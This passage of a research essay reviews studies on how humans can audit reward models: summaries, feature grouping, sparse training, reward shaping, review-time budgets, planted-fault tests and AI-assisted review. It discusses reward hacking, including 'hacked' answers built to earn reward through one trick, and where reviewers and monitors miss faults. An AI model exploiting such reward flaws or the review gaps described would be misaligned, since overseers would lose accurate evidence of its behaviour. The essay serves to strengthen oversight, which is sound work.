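The study began with simulated users, small decision trees trained on ten examples of each task. One version could add up all the weighted features. Another, meant to represent a person with little time, used only the two largest weights. The researchers looked at 18 combinations of task, model and user, picked four in which the kind of explanation made a difference, and tested those four on people.

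The human participants diagnosed imaginary aliens, with the explanation presented as advice from an "alien researcher". Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of ten people per combination of task and explanation. Participants studied ten solved cases and then answered 30 new ones. In the forbidden-feature task, they had to say whether a doctor had used a measurement that the law prohibited.

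| Task | Best for simulated users | All participants | Better-performing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Faithful beat the other three |
| Counterfactual task | Robust | Robust beat sparse | Robust beat the other three |
| Simulation without time pressure | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust | Faithful beat robust and sparse-and-robust |
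| Simulation under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

The result for forbidden features is the clearest (p < 0.01 for each comparison). The forbidden measurement often had a small influence, which a list of the two largest weights showed as zero. One participant noticed that the researcher "seems to think Glow was 0" even when the doctor had used it. An auditor looking for a feature that should earn no reward has the same task, and a short list of the most important features is poorly suited to it.

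The evidence that sparse explanations work better under time pressure is much weaker. The advantage appeared in simulated users and in the higher-scoring half of the participants, but not in the full group. Nofshin and colleagues chose that half using scores from the same test, separately for each kind of explanation, which left about five people per group and removed much of the natural variation. Even in this half, sparse explanations did not do significantly better than robust ones. Of the 17 differences found in simulated users, 7 held in the full group and 13 in the higher-scoring half.

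Each task also used a different model, so the best explanation may depend on the model as much as on the task. In the simulation task, an alien's health depended on one measurement at a time, and two weights were enough to describe it. The researchers had to pad the faithful explanation with extra weights to make it longer, so shortening it removed only the padding. In the forbidden-feature task, the model used about nine measurements. Explanations with only two weights gave the wrong output in 45% of cases, compared with 5% for the faithful ones.

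Robust explanations did well on the counterfactual task for a similar reason. The risk score in that task followed a steady trend with small waves on top. Faithful explanations described the slope of the nearest wave, which doesn't reliably predict what happens after a large change. Robust ones gave the same weights for every alien and described the trend. Surprisingly, many participants who received robust explanations stopped consulting them and worked out the trend from the solved cases.

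A linear reward with fixed weights is already robust in this sense and faithful. But some rewards, such as ArmoRM, change their weights with the prompt, so a reviewer who reads the weights for one prompt may wrongly predict the effect of the same edit under another.

### How wrong an explanation can be

Nofshin and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation, while *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested one kind at decreasing levels of correctness. Its 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained an added peak or valley. The rest of the line had natural-looking peaks and valleys, so people needed the explanation, a coloured band, to know where to look.

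The researchers shifted the band so that it overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one of these levels. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern | People who said they understood the AI |
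|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, with no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data fit both a drop of 15 percentage points and no drop. This suggests that explanations stop being useful somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, but the experiment doesn't show where.

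The averages don't show how sharply participants differed. With a fully correct band, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others were close to guessing. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. An incorrect explanation therefore seems to prevent some people from working out the rule but make little difference to those who wouldn't have worked it out anyway.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. More than a third of those with the worst explanations said they understood how the AI worked, although that group did little better than chance. People's ratings of their understanding were modestly linked to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. A reviewer's confidence in a summary is therefore weak evidence that the summary is right.

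These percentages don't correspond directly to a summary's fidelity, because the band pointed to the wrong place, while a short summary is usually accurate but incomplete. The band is more like a mislabelled feature, which directs the reviewer's attention to a property that doesn't matter. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the worst bands were harmful or just useless.

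### Grouping features

An abstraction covers everything in the reward but gives less detail. In the chatbot example, a designer might merge politeness and agreement into "pleasing tone" and give each the average weight of 0.65. Answer A would then score 2.95 and answer B 3.2, so B still wins. The list has three items instead of four, but a reviewer reading it would not learn that agreeing with mistakes raises the score.

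The information-bottleneck study by Sanneman and colleagues offers a way to choose groups automatically and measures what they cost the reader. The method looks for groups Z that maximise

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

X is the detailed description, such as a square on a grid, Y is its reward, and Z is the group it belongs to. I(Y;Z) is how many bits the group gives about the reward, and I(X;Z), called the complexity, is how many bits it keeps about the details. The complexity is zero with a single group, one bit with two groups of equal size, and two bits with four groups of equal size. A larger β produces fewer, broader groups.

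The researchers measured the quality of a grouping by its distortion, the average squared error from predicting each square's reward as the average of its group. Take four squares with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.5. Grouping the two high squares together and the two low ones together gives averages of 0.8 and −0.4 and a distortion of 0.01. Pairing 0.9 with −0.3 and 0.7 with −0.5 gives a distortion of 0.36, almost as bad as the 0.37 from putting all four in one group. Both pairings have the same complexity, so the number of items on a list is a poor guide to its quality.

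The experiments used this fact to vary complexity and distortion separately. Some groupings followed the true reward, while others followed something irrelevant, such as a square's column. Participants saw the groupings as heat maps with between one and eight regions. In one experiment, 51 people worked with two five-by-five grids. On one grid, rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square, and on the other they were random. In the other experiment, 47 people worked with rewards attached to colours. The analysis left out six people from the first experiment and two from the second.

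Participants ranked features by importance, showed the best route through a grid and rated their workload. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Reward | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Distance grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant, p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant, p = 0.06) |
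| Colours, stepped reward | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant, p = 0.11) |

All the other correlations had p < 0.001. Only one of the four links between complexity and workload was significant by itself. When the researchers combined the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, complexity significantly raised workload in both experiments. On the grids, the fitted workload score was about 80 with a single group and 147 with four equal groups. The combined analysis still found no significant link between distortion and best demonstration for colours (p = 0.12).

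Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the failure with colours occurred because people could often guess the best route and because the heat map was separate from the grid where they had to use it. On the square grids, the heat map covered the route itself. A reviewer who reads about a feature on one screen and checks answers on another might have the same trouble.

The very strong correlations for feature ranking may be partly mechanical, because even someone who reads a heat map perfectly can't rank two squares correctly if the map gives them the same colour. Distortion would then be more a limit on what people could learn than a measure of how well they learned it.

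The study doesn't identify a best number of groups, though the researchers suspect that very coarse groups might eventually increase workload because people would struggle to interpret them. The study's regions were squares and colours, not weighted properties of text. The method also needed the true reward to form the groups. Developers who want to explain a reward they already have can meet that requirement, but grouping a chatbot's possible answers would take much more computation.

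### Training on fewer features

Training a smaller reward lets the reviewer read all of it, which removes the risk that a summary hides part of the score, but the reward may get worse. SARM got only slightly worse when it was allowed fewer active features. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a small scoring layer learns from selected autoencoder features related to human preferences.

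Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, measured how a preference for sparsity changes what a reward model learns. Their model has five scoring heads, and a router gives each head a weight based on the prompt. Ordinary training spread the weight almost evenly, so every head contributed to every score. The researchers then added penalties that encouraged the model to use few heads on each prompt, to use all of them across the dataset, and to make the heads' judgements differ.

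The penalties made the heads more specialised. Of the 50 test prompts on which each head had the most weight, an average of 84.8% belonged to that head's main category, such as cooking or fiction, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. Accuracy at predicting human preferences fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, about the same as for a model with a single head. The loss was mainly in the broad academic and professional categories, where the router often gave the most weight to a head that wasn't the best one.

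With the penalties, a reviewer can concentrate on one head for most prompts. But a category label such as "cooking" shows only which prompts the head applies to. Each head is still an ordinary linear head, so the reviewer can't tell from the label whether the head rewards safe instructions or long ones.

Developers also have to decide which features to drop. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest asking people why they prefer one option and treating whatever they don't mention as irrelevant. Suppose a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B and mentions accuracy and agreement, but not length. The software adds a comparison in which the answers' lengths are swapped and A still wins. After many such comparisons, the weight on length moves towards zero. In a user study about choosing mushrooms, the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort.

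The weakness of this method is that people may forget to mention something that matters to them, like the laptop in the robot study by Merker and colleagues. The method of Peng and colleagues would then treat the laptop as irrelevant, and the trained reward would no longer protect it.

Counting features is also an unreliable way to choose among candidate models. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) compared several automatic measures of interpretability, including the number of non-zero features, and found that they led to different choices of model. The measure that suited people seemed to vary with the dataset. The paper suggests asking people to try a few examples from each model, since even a noisy measurement of how interpretable people find it can be more useful than a precise proxy.

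### Rewriting without changing the best behaviour

Sometimes a reward looks complicated only because of how someone wrote it. Jenner and Gleave search for a simpler version using potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for every step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the terms cancel:

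$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero in the final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so the best behaviour is the same under both rewards.

In a corridor of three squares, for example, an agent starts at one end and earns 1 for reaching the goal at the other. To guide it, someone adds shaping that gives an extra 1 for each step forward and subtracts 1 for each step back. The reward now has a value for every move, but without discounting, any route from the start to the goal earns exactly 2 more than before, including routes that double back. Removing the shaping gives the reviewer one number to read instead of several.

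The researchers' software searches for the Φ that brings the rewards closest to zero on average, or that makes them change least from one step to the next. This reduces the number of situations with a noticeable reward, which isn't the same as reducing the number of features. On a ten-by-ten grid, the software recovered something close to the original simple reward from three different kinds of shaping, including random shaping.

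Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. On the grid, those learned from comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy after rewriting. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the rewritten rewards were clearer than the learned ones but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise reflects real errors in the learned reward, because their method removed all of it when they started from a correct reward with shaping added. If so, the remaining noise is useful to an auditor. Jenner and Gleave judged the results from plots and didn't test whether other people understood the rewritten rewards better.

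They also warn that two rewards with the same best behaviour can differ in how easily an agent learns from them. In the corridor, the shaped reward gives the agent feedback from the first step, while the simple one gives none until the agent reaches the goal. A real training run might succeed with one and fail with the other, so a reviewer who reads only the simple version could misjudge what training will produce.

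Potential shaping can remove little from the reward model of a chatbot that receives one score for each finished answer. Because there is only one step, shaping can only add or subtract an amount that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Developers can use it to drop a term of that kind, but not to simplify the comparison between answers. The method could be more useful for systems that earn rewards at many points during a long task.

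### Conditions for each operation

The table shows when each operation is likely to help a reviewer. Some entries have no human evidence behind them, and no experiment compared all four operations on the same reward.

| Operation | Likely to help when | Likely to harm when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on fewer features | The smaller reward is nearly as accurate and its parts have distinct, readable meanings | People care about a dropped feature but didn't mention it | Accuracy and specialisation tests by Wang and colleagues; the apartment experiments for simulation |
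| Showing a summary | The reviewer has to predict scores quickly, and the hidden features can't outweigh the visible gap | The reviewer is looking for a feature that shouldn't count, or training can exploit the hidden ones | Small groups of people in Nofshin and colleagues; legal experts in Lakkaraju and Bastani; arithmetic for the effect of training |
| Grouping features | Everything in a group has a similar effect on the reward | A group mixes acceptable features with unacceptable ones, or its members have very different effects | People in Sanneman and colleagues for similar effects; the "pleasing tone" example for mixed groups |
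| Rewriting the reward | Shaping makes a step-by-step reward look complicated | The reviewer needs to know how training will go, not only what the best behaviour is | Grid and car tasks in Jenner and Gleave, without a user study |

Summarizing or grouping features has a practical advantage over training a reward model with fewer features, because the full list is still available. A reviewer can use the short version to predict a score, then check the rest for features that should earn no reward.

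## Setting a budget for human review

A review budget is the features, cases and hours that a developer assigns to human review of a reward model. The developer can estimate its size from the time it takes to judge each feature and its weight, check how features interact, and review cases that the model has scored.

$$T = F\,t_F + K\,t_K + n\,t_C$$

T is the total time, F is the number of features, K is the number of feature pairs to check, and n is now the number of cases. Each t is the average time for one item. No study seems to have measured these times for reward models, so the example below uses assumed times and rates, which a developer should replace with measurements.

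| Task | Number of items | Assumed time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging features and weights | 20 | 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| Checking pairs of features | 190 | 5 minutes | About 16 hours |
| Reviewing scored cases | 299 | 4 minutes | About 20 hours |

The whole review takes about 41 hours. Cutting the list to 10 features would save 2.5 hours on features and about 12 on pairs, because 10 features form only 45 pairs, but it would not reduce the time spent on cases.

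Some evidence supports the estimate of four minutes per case. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people searched the web to check single sentences written by Google's Gemini. They rated about 25 sentences an hour from the full set, and about 14 an hour when the set contained only sentences that an AI fact-checker was less sure about. A whole answer contains many sentences, so four minutes may be optimistic.

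### What the reading time buys

Checking pairs makes sense even for a purely additive reward, because two features can count the same thing. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that when criteria in a rubric overlap, an agent can lose points under several of them for one early mistake. It also warns of "phantom" criteria, requirements that a language model adds to a rubric although the task never stated them. A reviewer can find a phantom criterion by checking it against the task, but has to compare criteria with each other to find an overlap.

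Software could shorten the work by measuring which pairs of features rise and fall together across thousands of answers, so that people review only those pairs. It would miss pairs whose features rarely occur together in the sample.

More hours don't guarantee a correct review. Suppose a reviewer judges 20 features, with a 95% chance of getting each one right. On average, one judgement will be wrong, whether or not errors are independent. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judgements are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If errors cluster, for example because the reviewer misunderstood the safety policy, a flawless review is more likely, and so is one with several mistakes.

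A second reviewer would add another 5 hours. Under the generous assumptions that the two make independent errors and settle every disagreement correctly, both would be wrong about only 0.25% of features, and the chance of getting all 20 right would rise to 95%.

### How many scored cases to review

A feature can look right on the list and still go wrong on real answers, because its label is misleading or the software measures it badly. Reviewers find such faults by looking at scored cases. Let p be the share of cases in which a fault shows, and let q be the reviewer's hit rate, the chance of noticing the fault when it does show. One randomly chosen case then reveals the fault with probability pq, and n cases all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − pq)ⁿ. The chance of detecting it at least once is

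$$P = 1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

To find how many cases a given P requires, solve for n and round up:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-pq)}$$

For a 95% chance of detection, this is close to 3/(pq) when pq is small.

| Share of cases showing the fault | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

The 299 cases in the budget are therefore enough only if the reviewer never misses a fault. A reviewer with a hit rate of 50% needs about 40 hours for the case review instead of 20, which raises the whole budget to about 61 hours. The same reviewer would need about 400 hours of case review for a fault that shows in one case in a thousand.

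Published audits can be much smaller. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes a check of an AI judge in which people labelled 100 cases without seeing the judge's decisions, and disagreed with three of them. That is enough for a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy. But a sample of 100 cases has only a 63% chance of including a fault that appears in 1% of cases, and a reviewer who notices the fault half the time it appears has only a 39% chance of catching it.

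The formula applies when reviewers draw cases at random from the answers that matter. Training changes those answers, so a developer should spread the sample over several stages of training.

Reviewers with the same average hit rate can also differ in how much they gain from seeing more cases. A reviewer who notices every kind of fault half the time will catch almost any of them after enough cases. A reviewer who always notices half the kinds of fault and never notices the rest also averages 50%, but extra cases won't help them find the faults they miss.

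The formula leaves out the time spent on false alarms. Among 598 cases, a fault that appears in 1% of cases would show up about six times, and a reviewer with a 50% hit rate would notice three. If the same reviewer also objects to 10% of the sound cases, that adds about 59 false alarms. Following up all 62 objections for 15 minutes each would take more than 15 hours.

Whether the total is reasonable depends on how much time a missed fault would waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out the break-even point for an AI reviewer checking financial figures. Checking every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a full check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. By the same reasoning, if a bad reward would require 1,000 hours of repair and retraining, a 41-hour review is worthwhile when it has more than about a 4% chance of preventing that.

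### Measuring the hit rate with planted faults

Developers can estimate q by planting known faults among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find. Software testers used this method in the 1970s, adding bugs to a program to estimate how many real ones a tester would miss.

A planted fault should differ from a sound case in only one respect, or reviewers may notice it for the wrong reason. *HARVE* (2026) describes how to build such pairs for reward models. Each pair has a correct answer and a "hacked" one with the same length, structure and tone but one specific trick for earning reward. For rubrics, a developer could also plant wrong verdicts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives real examples to copy, in which AI judges overlooked a stated requirement or imposed one that the rubric never mentioned. The test also needs sound cases, to measure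 false alarms.

Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults. The estimate of q is 70%, but 20 faults are few. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat q + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

Here q̂ is the share of planted faults that the reviewer finds, m is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. For a fault that shows in 1% of cases, the required sample is 351 cases if the true share is at the top of that range and 623 if it is at the bottom, so a cautious developer would budget for 623. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 78% and reduce the cautious sample to 498. At four minutes per case, reviewing the 80 extra planted cases takes slightly over five hours, and the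 smaller sample saves more than eight, though someone also has to write the extra cases.

The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the reviewers missed. If they find 70% of the planted faults and seven different real ones, the model probably had about ten real faults, of which about three remain. With the interval for 14 of 20, the number remaining could be from about one to eight. This calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

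### Why real faults may be harder to find

Planted faults tend to be clear ones, because the people who plant them have to be able to prove that they are faults. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted wrong scores among an AI's ratings of teaching videos, then discarded 8 of the 34 because experts disagreed about the right score or nobody could identify the error from the video alone. Real faults don't go through that selection. The experts caught 55% of planted scores that were four points off on a five-point scale, but only 29% of those two points off. A developer who plants large faults will therefore overestimate how well reviewers find small ones.

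Omissions are also hard to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. The study tested AI systems rather than people, but a person auditing a reward model faces a similar problem when a feature is missing.

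Reviewers also catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target in images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. A reviewer might therefore catch 93% of faults in a test set where half the cases are faulty, but only 70% in the real sample. Mixing 20 planted faults into 600 real cases would keep faults rare, at about 4% of the total if a real fault shows in 1% of cases.

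But planted faults can change the hit rate they are meant to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and telling the students afterwards where it was, made them better at finding the other Ts. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly at finding the kind that the extra displays contained. Airports in many countries use a related system, which projects fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage and tells screeners when they have found one.

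If the same holds for reward models, planting flattery would make reviewers more alert to flattery but do little to help them notice other faults. The hit rate measured on planted faults would then overstate how often reviewers catch faults the developer didn't think to plant. It is uncertain how far the effect carries over, because finding a letter takes seconds and requires no judgement about quality.

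### Why a second reviewer may add little

Two reviewers who each find half the faults would together find 75% if their misses were independent. In practice, some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each still finds 50% of all faults on average, but together they find only 59%.

Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second reviewer helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, but Becker and colleagues note that another team found a benefit from double reading. *EduPanel* gives an example of reviewers missing the same error. A biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially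 correct, although the AI judge flagged the error. If each expert had an independent 50% chance of noticing it, all 12 would miss it about once in 4,000 times.

Chen and Howe also tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader. Each observer viewed half as many ordinary images and spent the rest of the time on extra images that always contained a target. Observers took longer to declare an image clear, 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 in the first of two experiments. In the more realistic second experiment, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers saw no convincing improvement in their ability to tell images with targets from those without. Becker and colleagues found no such rise in false alarms. Each of Chen and Howe's experiments had only seven pairs of initial observers for double reading, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

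To measure how much two reviewers overlap in what they miss, a developer can give both the same planted faults and count those that neither finds. If they miss the same ones, the money may be better spent on a reviewer with different expertise.

### A procedure for the review

The experiments on readable models suggest four rules for organising the work, but researchers have tested only one of them directly, and none on reward models.

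| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each case before seeing its score | Inferred | A comparison between separate apartment experiments |
| Flag unusual cases | Tested on apartment prices | Random assignment to a warning or no warning |
| Show weights only on request | Untested suggestion | Proposed by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Review large models in parts | Inferred | Experiments on designing rewards by Ratner and colleagues |

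Reviewers should rate a case before they see its score or the weights, because people who had studied the apartment model's weights gave first estimates closer to its predictions. Software can then compare these blind ratings with the reward's ranking and, without taking any more human time, calculate the alignment score that Muslimani and colleagues used in the hunger-and-thirst game. In that game, scores based on 12 ranked runs correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, but a chatbot would need a larger sample.

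The researchers who gave the warnings in the apartment experiment already knew which apartments were odd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a separate model to detect outliers, but they did not test this. People may choose sensible cases on their own once they give up on checking everything. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the domain experts overseeing an AI that graded exams first tried to regrade every paper. When they realised they couldn't, they proposed checking unusual answers and papers with zero or full marks.

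Automated tests can also flag answers for review. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes software that rewrites answers in a different style while keeping their meaning. These rewrites often reduced the tested reward models' confidence in their preferences. Reviewers could start with the answers whose scores changed most.

Flagging raises p, the share of reviewed cases that show a given fault. If a fault appears in 10% of flagged cases instead of 1% of all cases, a perfect reviewer needs 29 cases instead of 299. If the flags don't match a fault, p may fall to zero, so part of the sample has to stay random.

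Reviewers who judge features have to read the weights, so a developer can hide the weights only from reviewers who judge cases. One reviewer could read the weights and design cases that might exploit them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartments that had extra bathrooms, and another could judge those cases without seeing the weights. No experiment has compared this arrangement with a single reviewer who does both.

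Reviewing in parts saves time mainly on checking pairs of features. Four groups of five features contain 40 pairs, which take a little over 3 hours instead of 16. The other 150 pairs cross between groups, and nobody would check them unless software picked some out. Dividing the answers is riskier. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model split questions into smaller ones and gave people the ones where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but didn't improve on detecting deception. The model had split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. For this reason, someone should still read whole answers.

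### AI assistance for reviewers

No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether AI assistance helps people find faults in a reward model. The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking rubric scores, facts and legal documents.

In the *EduPanel* study, 12 experts first rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria on their own. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention that 26 wrong scores had been planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

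If reviewers caught 44% of the faulty scores from a rubric-based reward, they would need to review 680 cases to detect a fault that affects 1% of cases. The 44% may be too high, because a reviewer can disagree with a score without knowing what is wrong with it. Experts also seldom revised their own ratings, whether they doubted the AI's score or agreed with it. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was planted and 17% where it was correct. A developer should therefore record whether reviewers disagree with a score, as well as their final rating.

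Dong and colleagues also found that the experts' average error on the unaltered scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's ratings. But one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, and the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference scores were based only on the experts' blind ratings. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice could explain some of the change.

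The kind of help raters get matters more than whether they get any. Jain and colleagues gave different groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, then looked at the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

| Help shown | Rater accuracy when the AI was right | Rater accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
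| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict gave the largest benefit when the AI was right, but it also led them to accept the AI's mistakes. Showing only the evidence helped less but did no detectable harm. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to highlight the passages that activated a feature without saying whether the feature is sound.

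*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though it did not include an assistant that showed only a verdict for comparison. It tested an assistant that pointed to relevant passages while people checked debt cases against a list of legal requirements. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time per requirement fell by more than a quarter. This task is closer than fact-checking to checking an answer against a rubric. A similar saving would cut the 20 hours of case review to about 15.

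Suggested answers also lead people to over-rely on the AI. Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's top answer was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

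AI can also decide which cases people see. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone was correct on 87.7% of sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people who were given evidence took over the 15% on which the AI was least confident. This depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. On the deception tests used by Xu and colleagues, AI confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so routing by confidence could keep such cases from human reviewers.

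AI seems better at checking the form of the criteria than their substance. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of instruction files, which tell AI agents how to work on a software project. Given the same changes, three AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Strict scoring, which required the same concern in the same direction, accounts for some of the gap. But people also commented on omissions far more often than the AI reviewers did, and every system in Litvak's test sometimes failed to find errors of this kind.

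A reasonable division of labour is for AI to flag criteria and for people to decide what to do with them. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model marked rubric items that looked ambiguous or combined several requirements. An expert then kept, rewrote, split, merged or deleted each one, and an independent reviewer checked the result. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds, which a budget should allow for. Letting the AI do the rewriting is riskier. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that having a language model expand criteria written by experts lowered the agreement between human and AI graders by 15% to 20%.

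The best form of help can change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence now made them less accurate (p = 0.004). A developer who relies on an assistant should therefore repeat the planted-fault test periodically, giving the assistant to only some of the reviewers.
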